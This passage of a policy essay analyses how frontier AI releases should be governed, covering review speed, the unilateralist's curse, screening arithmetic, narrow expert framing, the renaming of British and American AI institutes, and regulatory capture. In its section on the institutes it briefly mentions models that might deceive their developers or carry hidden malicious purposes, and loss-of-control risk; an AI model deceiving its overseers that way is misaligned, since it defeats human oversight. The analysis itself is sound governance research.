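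Large groups may also fail to decide at all. Roberts describes how rival interests in Oakland, California, fought for years over dredging the harbour for larger ships. Los Angeles expanded its own port and took the business that Oakland couldn't handle. But Los Angeles did this by getting many agencies and cities to cooperate, so the case is more an argument against deadlock than for authority.

The table compares several decisions about AI with one about a nuclear reactor. The last column shows how many flagship models Anthropic and OpenAI would release in the same time at their 2026 pace.

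| Decision | From | To | Time taken | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | Warning about Astra, early August 2026 | Announcement, 18 August 2026 | Under 3 weeks | 1 at most |
| American executive order on frontier models | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Signature, 2 June 2026 | About 2 months | 3 |
| Chinese technical standard for chatbots | Interim Measures in force, August 2023 | Publication, February 2024 | About 6 months | 10 |
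| American construction permit for a reactor at Clinch River | Start of review, July 2025 | Permit, September 2026 | 14 months | 22 |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | Start of negotiations, 2022 | Opening for signature, September 2024 | Over 2 years | About 40 |
| European Union's AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | Over 5 years | About 100 |

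The quickest decisions needed the fewest people to agree. OpenAI's managers only had to convince each other, and President Trump needed nobody's vote. Trump still hesitated. In May he walked away from a draft that gave officials 90 days with a new model, rather than the 30 in the order he later signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even 30 days is longer than Anthropic's recent interval between models, so officials could still be testing one model when the next is ready.

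This comparison slightly undervalues slow decisions, because they accomplish more. The AI Act took over five years, but the European Commission can now apply it to each new model without going back to the member states. A slow legislature can set up a body that is able to act fast, though it is less certain that the body will do so.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at most five commissioners, yet it was slow for decades. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors, wrote that the agency had often taken five years or more to review a large reactor. According to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, the agency received the plans for this small reactor in January 2017. It certified the design six years later. In its account of the lessons from that review, the NRC counted seven designs certified since the mid-1990s.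 Anthropic and OpenAI released twice as many models in nine months. Weak demand for reactors explains some of the difference, but not the length of each review.

The agency has since become much faster without reducing the number of people in charge. An executive order of May 2025 set deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 for some other reviews. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that staff finished reviewing a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The permit for Clinch River, in Tennessee, took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Before that, the agency had cut up to eight months from some schedules by running parts of a review in parallel and managing them better, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*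 (2025). Procedure and political pressure seem to affect speed at least as much as the number of people deciding.

Official review times also leave out some of the work. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that the NRC kept to an 18-month schedule for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas. But their designer, X-energy, had been talking to the agency since 2018, according to Utility Dive, and the owner needs a second licence before it can run them. Changing the rules takes longer than such a review. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026), the licensing framework that the NRC introduced in March 2026 was its first new one since 1989. The agency had been working on it since at least 2021.

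The harm from a slow review depends on what the developer may do in the meantime. Under a licence, the developer waits, so the delay holds back good models as well as bad ones. Under a power to block, or a voluntary test, the model may already be on sale. The shortest review on the NRC's list took ten months. If use of a model halves every six weeks, less than 1 per cent would remain by the end of such a review. Vercel's customers write software and probably switch sooner than most people, but even if use took three times as long to halve, only about a fifth would remain.

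So an authority for frontier AI would have to finish its reviews within weeks or be able to stop a model first and examine it afterwards. Stopping first is less drastic if the authority can reverse the decision quickly, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted its controls on Fable 5 within a month of imposing them.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and released them in Australia. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a problem that arises whenever several people can each take a step that affects everyone.

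Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release, that *n* developers could each release something like it, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. One developer holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their judgements are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.05 and there are six developers, this comes to about 26 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single decider. With twelve developers, the number that METR found to have safety frameworks, it is 46 per cent. The value of 0.05 is illustrative, since nobody knows the true one.

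Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person in six will wrongly act. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about one half.

Everyone in this model wants what is best for all, and their estimates are right on average. But the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner tends to be whoever overvalued the item most. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) argued that the creators' judgement alone should not govern such a technology, "however well intentioned". The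 model strengthens this argument, because with several developers, good intentions would not prevent a bad release even if every developer had them. Commercial pressure presumably makes *p* larger.

Developers also differ in how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistent criteria for accepting risk among the things the field still lacks. Two developers could measure the same danger correctly and still disagree about whether to release a model, and the one that tolerates more risk would then decide the outcome by releasing. A common standard would remove this difference even if each developer still applied it independently. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the idea, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From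 the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

The figure of 26 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic. Developers hire each other's staff, use many of the same tests and consult the same few outside evaluators. If all six always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5 per cent, and a central authority would not reduce it. If half of each developer's 5 per cent came from a flaw that all six shared, such as a test that misses a danger, the risk would be about 17 per cent.

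People who know about the curse can also correct for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, as is often assumed, because those who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone decider should act on any estimate of an action's value above zero, but each of two deciders should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. A developer could follow this rule without consulting anybody, but it would lose sales to a rival that ignored it, and the rule gives the right answer only if everyone follows it.

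A different objection is that the world owes a lot to people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede this may be so, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform held people back in the past, so a bias towards acting may have done some good. This second reply suggests that the curse is a serious matter for frontier AI, because competition pushes developers to release models and so adds to the bias towards acting rather than offsetting it.

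### One decision, or one decider?

Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest person in the group decides. This removes the unilateralist's curse because only one estimate counts, but it doesn't correct that person's mistakes. A majority vote does better. If six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a model, the chance that at least four of them do so is less than one in 10,000.

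So the curse is an argument for making a single decision that binds everyone, but not for leaving that decision to one person or a very small group. A vote limited to developers would leave out the most cautious people, those who could have built frontier models but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous. Including officials or outside experts could make the vote more balanced, provided they didn't all rely on the developers' evidence.

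*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Suppose each screener independently passes 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. If two screeners must both approve, 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of good projects get through, along with 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of bad ones. If either can approve, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96 per cent of good projects and 36 per cent of bad ones get through.

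Without regulation, frontier AI is close to a polyarchy, because an ability that one developer withholds may soon appear in another's product. Licensing turns it into a two-level hierarchy, because both the developer and the licensing agency must approve a model's release.

Which arrangement is better depends on how much damage a bad model does. The table uses 100 hypothetical models, of which 90 are good and worth one unit each, and 10 are bad. It adds a panel of five who decide by majority, and leaves out the cost of screening.

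| Rule | Good models passed | Bad models passed | Net benefit if a bad model costs 2 units | Net benefit if it costs 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 4% | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| One person decides | 80% | 20% | 68.0 | 32.0 |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 36% | 79.2 | 14.4 |
| Three of five must approve | 94% | 6% | 83.6 | 73.2 |

With one or two screeners, all three rules do equally well when a bad model does nine units of harm, because the total harm from bad models then equals the total benefit of good ones. Requiring both approvals is better when the harm is above nine, and accepting either is better when it is below. Much of the dispute over licensing is about how much harm a bad model can do, which the arithmetic can't settle. Someone who thinks the worst a model can do is embarrass its maker will want one approval, while someone who fears a pandemic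 will want several.

The panel of five does better than the others at either cost, but it needs 500 evaluations for 100 models. A single person needs 100, and a hierarchy needs 174 because the second screener sees only the 74 models that the first passed. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 article treats the cost of evaluation as central, since an organisation that could evaluate for free could easily avoid mistakes altogether. This cost matters a great deal when a new flagship appears every 19 days and few people can test one. A small authority is faster and cheaper than a larger panel, but not more accurate.

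All these figures assume independent errors. An agency that reads only the developer's test results will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes. If it repeated all of them, requiring its approval would leave the results at 80 and 20 per cent and only add delay. This is a good reason to give an agency its own testers, or the help of an institute such as AISI.

### When the one decider is wrong

With a single decider, dangerous releases happen on fewer occasions but more can happen at once, so their average number does not fall. If six developers each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model, they will release 0.3 such models on average. An authority that rules on this kind of model for all six, and errs as often as each developer would, will be wrong one time in 20. All six can then go ahead, so the average is still 0.3.

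This helps when the first release does most of the damage, as it would if a model revealed a new method for making a pathogen. It does not help when the harm grows with each product, as it might with a tendency to reject certain job applicants, and it could make things worse if society can cope with one faulty system at a time but not with six.

Frequent releases also reduce the advantage of having a single authority decide. An authority that judges six dangerous models one after another, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error each time, has a 26 per cent chance of letting at least one through. The risk is the same if six developers each judge one model with that error rate.

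An authority's quality may also change. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), a study of how organisations appoint managers, found that quality varies more over time in more centralised systems. One very capable person at the top can improve every appointment, and by the same reasoning a poor one can make them all worse. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026, so a competent authority might lose its competence within months.

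### Where an authority's reach ends

All of this assumes that the authority can bind everyone who might release a dangerous model. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when people defer to national laws, the unilateralist's curse may reappear between nations, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

Two national authorities would still be better than none. If America and China each had one, and each authority had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent. But if America had an authority and five Chinese developers decided for themselves, there would again be six deciders and a risk of 26 per cent.

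China has more than five such developers. 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models from ten of them in the same 265 days, twice the number from Anthropic and OpenAI. China's registration of chatbots, which mainly checks the content of their answers, gives other countries little protection against a model that is good at hacking. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so an American refusal might delay a dangerous ability by only a few months.

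Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. No authority can recall the copies, so the first release is the decision that matters, as it was with Austin's rabbits. Western developers do this too. Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web, but European officials at least have authority over Mistral, which is based in Paris.

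Governments can try to control the users instead. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models with downloadable weights (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. Such a ban can keep a flawed model out of a power station, but it would not stop a criminal from using the model to attack one.

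The remaining possibility is to extend the authority across borders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses merging the work of rival developers into one global project, which could balance development against safety research. This would be an authoritative strategy for the whole world. The paper warns that the project might need more coordination between states than has ever been achieved, and that it could become powerful compared with any single member country.

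Rival states might still find it in their interest to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each compare the expected gains from racing with the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers, though the survey results differ widely. Both countries find it rational to pause mainly when they are nearly level, presumably because neither can then count on winning. Whether America and China are nearly level depends on how much a lead of a few months matters.

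Existing agreements are much weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help developers avoid repeating each other's accidents, but without a common limit, each signatory still decides for itself which models are safe enough.

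Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If every major power must join an agreement, any one of them can block it, which is the opposite of the weakness Austin exploited. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, with the UN Security Council veto as their example. If six powers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good treaty, it would fail 26 per cent of the time, even if all of them wanted what was best for the world. A year would also be quick, given that the Council of Europe's negotiators needed more than two. At their 2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 19 more flagship models in that year.

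## Narrow framing: what a small group of experts leaves out

When several developers each write their own tests, one may look for a danger the others overlooked. A single authority works from one list of dangers, so nobody tests for a danger missing from that list.

The list of harms tends to get shorter as the work goes on. A law or a minister gives the authority a mandate that covers some harms and leaves the rest to someone else, or to nobody. The authority's experts devise a test to measure those harms, starting with the ones they know how to count, and then set a pass/fail threshold. A harm that nobody measured can't affect the result, however serious it is. Each step may be reasonable on its own. Roberts's example of a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, shows how the steps together shorten the list, although other records of the case present the experts more favorably than she does.

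### How the EPA counted deaths at Tacoma

Asarco had run the smelter since 1905, and by the 1980s it was the only one in the country using high-arsenic ore. Erostrom's thesis on the case, *The Impact of Public Comment on Regulatory Decision-Making*, reports that the smelter released almost a quarter of the arsenic that entered America's air. It also employed about 600 people and, according to Time's *The EPA poses a choice between cancer risks and jobs*, brought the area some $35 million a year. In July 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit the smelter's emissions.

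The EPA was acting under a section of the Clean Air Act on hazardous air pollutants, so its mandate covered only arsenic in the air. Its estimate of the danger was narrower still, because it counted only lung cancers. Researchers had studied lung cancer in smelter workers, but they had no comparable studies of the other harms they suspected, which included nerve damage, stunted growth in children and problems at birth.

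The calculation was simple. The agency estimated how much arsenic people near the plant were breathing and multiplied it by a "unit risk", the chance that a lifetime of breathing one microgram per cubic metre would give someone cancer:

cancers per year = people × average concentration × unit risk ÷ 70

The 70 is the assumed lifetime in years. With the unit risk of 0.00429 that the agency eventually used, 100,000 people breathing a tenth of a microgram would suffer about 0.6 extra cancers a year.

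To estimate the concentrations, the agency used a computer model of how emissions spread. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Standards for Inorganic Arsenic* (1986), the final rule for the industry, lists the simplifying assumptions the agency generally made: the ground around a plant was fairly flat, the nearest weather records were representative, and people stayed near home all their lives. Roberts reports that Tacoma residents pointed out that the assumption about terrain was wrong for their area. The error may not have mattered much, because Erostrom found that the results changed little when the EPA, prompted by public comments, replaced the modelled concentrations with measured ones.

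The estimate did change a great deal for other reasons. In Erostrom's tables, it fell from 17.4 lung cancers a year in the 1983 proposal to 2.9 in the figures used for the 1986 final rule. Between the two, the agency raised the unit risk and widened the area around the smelter from 20 to 50 kilometres, which increased the population from 368,000 to 1.8 million. Both changes should have raised the estimate. A lower estimate of the plant's emissions, 129 tons a year instead of 310, explains only part of the fall. Robert Reich, a political economist who also wrote about the case, gives the earlier figure as about four, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Even after setting aside every harm except lung cancer, the experts were very unsure how many cases there would be.

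Roberts also says that the agency's analysts failed to address lost jobs, which is true of the model but not of the decision. The EPA considered three options: changing nothing, putting hoods over the furnaces known as converters, or requiring ore almost free of arsenic. It believed that the last would close the plant, and it proposed the hoods, which would have cut emissions by about 39 per cent. Ajax and Meyer (1987), in *Policy Consideration in the Selection of National Emission Standards*, list the effects of closure on workers and the community among the factors considered, along with local opinion. The agency therefore considered jobs at a late stage, as a reason to reject the strictest option. It had a figure for the cancers that arsenic might cause but none for what unemployment might do to people's health.

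### What the public could change

The EPA consulted the public far more than usual. It advertised on local television, ran three workshops, and held three days of hearings in Tacoma in November 1983, where more than 100 people spoke. It also received over 650 letters about the smelter. Most speakers supported the hoods as a fair compromise between jobs and health. Some people thought the agency was asking the town to vote, but its head, William Ruckelshaus, denied this, saying in a speech that "although I wanted to hear, I was not committed to heed".

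Erostrom tallied the effect of comments on the whole arsenic rule, which also covered other smelters and glass factories. He found that 89 per cent of the comments concerned the estimate of risk, and fewer than 2 per cent of those changed anything. Comments on technical matters were about 20 times as effective on average, and many came from companies with new data on costs and emissions.

The companies may have had better evidence, but they also had the right kind, because the rule was framed in terms of tons and dollars. Some residents wanted the agency to clean up the soil around the smelter. When Erostrom sorted the comments by what they asked for, he put that request in a category for comments that were "not applicable" or impossible to classify. He was right that a rule about air emissions couldn't deal with soil.

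Asarco announced in June 1984 that it would close the smelter, and closed it the following March. The plant had already been struggling to compete with cheap South American copper. The town lost the jobs even though the EPA never issued a rule for the plant, and nobody found out whether the hoods would have been enough.

The soil turned out to be a large problem. Under the EPA's supervision, Asarco later tested 3,570 properties and replaced soil at 2,436 of them, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Tacoma Smelter Plume*. The contamination covered about 1,000 square miles, and the department had a $94 million settlement to clean up some of it and manage the rest. The 1983 estimate would have missed this even with a perfect map of Tacoma's hills, because it covered only what people inhaled.

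### What nuclear experts weren't looking for

Roberts also cites nuclear power as an example of expert error, since procedures that were supposed to be failsafe did not prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1975 a study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor ran. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, when American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total. If Rasmussen's figure had been right, the chance of a melt by then would have been only about 2 per cent.

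One accident can't refute an estimate like this, since unlikely things do happen, but the causes of this accident cast more doubt on it. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the main problems were with people and organisation, while regulators had concentrated on equipment and on the sudden break of a very large pipe.

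Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed a good deal to the risk. So some of the experts knew, but the rules for licensing reactors were still built around a large pipe breaking. An authority can have the relevant findings and still leave them out of the test that decides who gets a licence.

### Two institutes change their names

The British and American testing institutes both began as AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 their governments renamed them and changed which harms each was supposed to look for.

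Britain went first, announcing on 14 February 2025 that its AI Security Institute would work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work wouldn't change. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute had already been doing little about bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

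The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who said he was "deeply concerned", and reported fears of a move from safety to national security. The agency did continue to study risks from AI models themselves. In a ministerial statement ten days after the announcement, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and in 2026 the agency investigated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. But its remit no longer includes discrimination, which already affects people who apply for jobs or loans.

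The American change went further. Under President Biden, the AI Safety Institute had worked on understanding and defining the risks of AI and advised on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", help industry, assess how America compared with its rivals, and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness.

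The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that are easy to show in a test. A tester can show that a model is able to break into a network by having it break into one. Showing that a model would deceive its developer if it had more power is much harder, and by the time somebody could do so convincingly, it might be too late to act. The statement mentions hidden malicious behaviour only in the item about "adversaries' AI systems". The centre's remit therefore plainly covers a Chinese model with a secret purpose, but it covers an American one only on a generous reading of the other items.

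The executive order of June 2026 shortened the list again, because the NSA designates models by hacking ability alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be designated. CAISI may still test such a model by agreement with its developer. But only designation leads to early access for hospitals and other defenders, so there is no procedure for acting on a finding about biology.

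The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the benchmark is classified, its criteria will not go through the public notice and comment that normally accompany federal standards. People in Tacoma could correct the EPA because it had published its data and calculations. A network engineer who suspects that the NSA's test is unrealistic has no published criteria to check, so they would not know which assumption to challenge.

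### Which experts, and asked what?

An authority's view of AI also depends on whom it consults. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared specialists' views with the general public's.

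| Study | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median 5%, or 10% with another wording |
| Karger and colleagues | 80 experts in various risks and 89 superforecasters | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% among AI specialists, 0.38% among superforecasters |
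| Pew | 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults | Will AI have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years? | Yes: 56% of experts, 17% of the public |
| Pew | The same | Will AI lead to fewer jobs over 20 years? | Yes: 39% of experts, 64% of the public |

Suppose an authority had to restrict AI development if a panel put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 1 per cent. It would have to act if the panel were made up of AI specialists, but would do nothing if they were superforecasters. Whoever appointed the panel would have made the decision, perhaps without realising it.

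Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, which may push the specialists' figure up. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and those skills may not carry over to an event without precedent. They also did badly on AI, giving only a 2.3 per cent chance in 2022 that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. The specialists did only somewhat better, at 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reviewed the results in 2025 and found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their view of the long-term risk. So an authority can't simply pick out the better forecasters and adopt their figure for extinction.

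The wording of a question also affects experts' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or something comparable, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10 per cent, although the second possibility is included in the first and so can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism apparently made the danger easier to imagine. An authority that asks its experts only about loss of control may get a higher estimate than one that asks about all dangers from AI at once.

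Pew found that AI specialists were much more optimistic than the public about AI's general effects and its effect on jobs. Among the specialists, 63 per cent of the men but 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The public may well be wrong about employment. But a panel of AI specialists would probably treat job losses as a minor matter, even though most of the people who have to live with its decisions would disagree.

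### Page's identity

A common remedy for narrow expertise is to mix the experts. The best mathematical argument for doing so comes from Scott Page, who studies complex systems and set it out in *The Difference* (2007). It concerns a group whose members each guess a number and then take the average. Page showed that

group error = average individual error − diversity

The group error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. The average individual error is the mean squared distance between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the group's average. The proof starts from the fact that, before squaring, each person's error is the group's error plus that person's difference from the group's average. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel, because differences from an average add up to zero.

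The table shows three panels, each guessing a quantity whose true value is 30.

| Guesses | Group's average | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 402.7 | 2.7 | 400 |
| 5, 20, 50 | 25 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 5, 20, 110 | 45 | 2,375 | 2,150 | 225 |

The members of the first panel nearly agree, perhaps because they trained in the same place, and an official might mistake their agreement for reliability. The second panel's members are hardly more accurate individually, but some guess too low and one too high, so their errors largely cancel out. The third panel is the most diverse but does worse than the second, because the member with the wildest guess adds more to the individual errors than to the diversity.

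So the identity does not mean that adding unusual opinions always helps. It holds for any set of numbers, so it is not evidence about how real panels perform. Nobody can calculate the group's error without knowing the true value, so an authority can't use the identity to work out whether 3 per cent, 0.38 per cent or a number between them is closest to the real chance of extinction.

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim in 2004. They published simulations in which randomly chosen problem-solvers often beat a team of the best individuals, because the best ones tended to search in the same way, and they supported this with a theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once repaired, and that the simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel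 Singer used further simulations to dispute this last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). This dispute doesn't affect the identity about averages, which is elementary algebra, but people who argue for mixed panels often cite the two results as if they were one.

The identity's main limitation for a wicked problem is that it applies only when everyone is estimating the same quantity. If three scientists at Tacoma had estimated the number of lung cancers, averaging their answers might have given a better estimate. An economist who said that 600 people would lose their jobs would not have improved that average, and neither would a resident who asked about the soil, because neither was estimating lung cancers. They disagreed with the scientists about which question the EPA should ask, and there is no true value against which to measure answers to that.

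Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that debates over whether an AI system is safe are vague in a way that mathematics alone can't resolve, because people have not settled what safety would mean where the system is used. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of options that are "on a par", meaning that each matters about as much as the other although no common scale can rank them. They propose giving the people affected a way to challenge a system's specification, and treating dissent as a sign that the specification may be wrong. This would bring up harms that an authority had left out, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

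### The case for a short list

One advantage of a narrow remit is that failure is easier to prove, as the Tacoma case shows. The EPA was years late in regulating arsenic. New York State sued, and in January 1983 a federal court ordered the agency to propose standards by July, rejecting its argument that acting on time had been administratively impossible. The state could win because Congress had named arsenic and set deadlines. If the law had merely told the EPA to keep the air clean, it would have been difficult to prove that the agency had failed. Similarly, it is easier to judge how well a testing institute has done if it was told to look into hacking than if it was told to make AI safe, because under the broader instruction it can nearly always point to something it has done.

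Specialising also makes for better tests. People who understood computer networks spent five months on Zero Energy. If AISI had had to measure discrimination and job losses as well with the same staff, it would probably have done all three poorly. CAISI has a much smaller budget to divide.

This defence works if somebody else looks after the rest. Britain's Information Commissioner and its Equality and Human Rights Commission can both act against discriminatory uses of AI, so parts of government could still act on bias after AISI dropped it. But neither has AISI's arrangements for testing models before release. In America, the June order gave no other agency a comparable benchmark for biological or any other danger. A short list is much easier to defend when the authority publishes what it left out and names who is responsible for each item. Doing so would also partly answer Churchman's worry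 that people mistake a partly tamed problem for a tame one.

A mixed panel can broaden the list of concerns, but members from different institutions may still share the same expertise. The EPA had a board of prominent, independent scientists review its health evidence on arsenic in a public meeting. The board confirmed that arsenic causes cancer in people, but as scientists reviewing a health document, its members were in no position to add the effect on jobs. Similarly, an AI panel of academics, company researchers and government engineers might look diverse even if all of them focus on computer security.

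An authority also should not expect a mixed panel to agree. Karger and colleagues had their specialists and superforecasters argue for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and the two sides hardly changed their views. In a later project by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the typical sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent, and the typical worrier at about 20 per cent. An authority that averaged these figures would hide the disagreement, which is the most important thing it had learned. It would do better to report both figures and say how its decision would differ under each.

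Rival assessors may broaden the range of concerns considered more than a panel does, because they don't have to agree. Commenters who thought the EPA's 20-kilometre circle was too small got it enlarged to 50. METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, found that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But rivals add to that range only where their lists of dangers differ. Since 2025 the British and American institutes have both put hacking and weapons at the top of theirs. Each can therefore check how well the other measures those dangers, but having two institutes gives little protection against a danger that neither has thought of.

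The timing of outsiders' involvement also matters. The EPA held its workshops in Tacoma after it had chosen the harm, the way to measure it and the three options. By then, residents could dispute the numbers but could not get the soil considered. An AI authority could ask people which harms worry them before its engineers spend five months building a test.

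## Regulatory capture: how the regulated come to steer the authority

Companies employ people to tell an authority what worries them, without waiting to be asked. Much of what these people say is useful, and an authority that refused to listen would write worse rules. Regulatory capture happens when companies use their influence to steer the authority towards their own interests and away from the public's.

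Companies influence officials most visibly through money, which pays for lobbyists and election campaigns. They also influence them through jobs, because an official may go easy on a company where they used to work or hope to work. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives two early examples from AI. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

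An authority may also depend on companies for what it knows. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls AI a prime example of an industry prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The last channel, a shared way of thinking, is the hardest to detect. Officials who admire the engineers they regulate may come to view the problem as the engineers do, even if nobody offers them anything.

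### Stigler's bidders

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Only the state can force people to do things, and an industry can profit from that power. In return, the industry can supply the votes and money that political parties need.

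His opening example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would hire somebody to defend the quota. A politician who opposed it would therefore face determined opposition from refiners and gain few votes in return.

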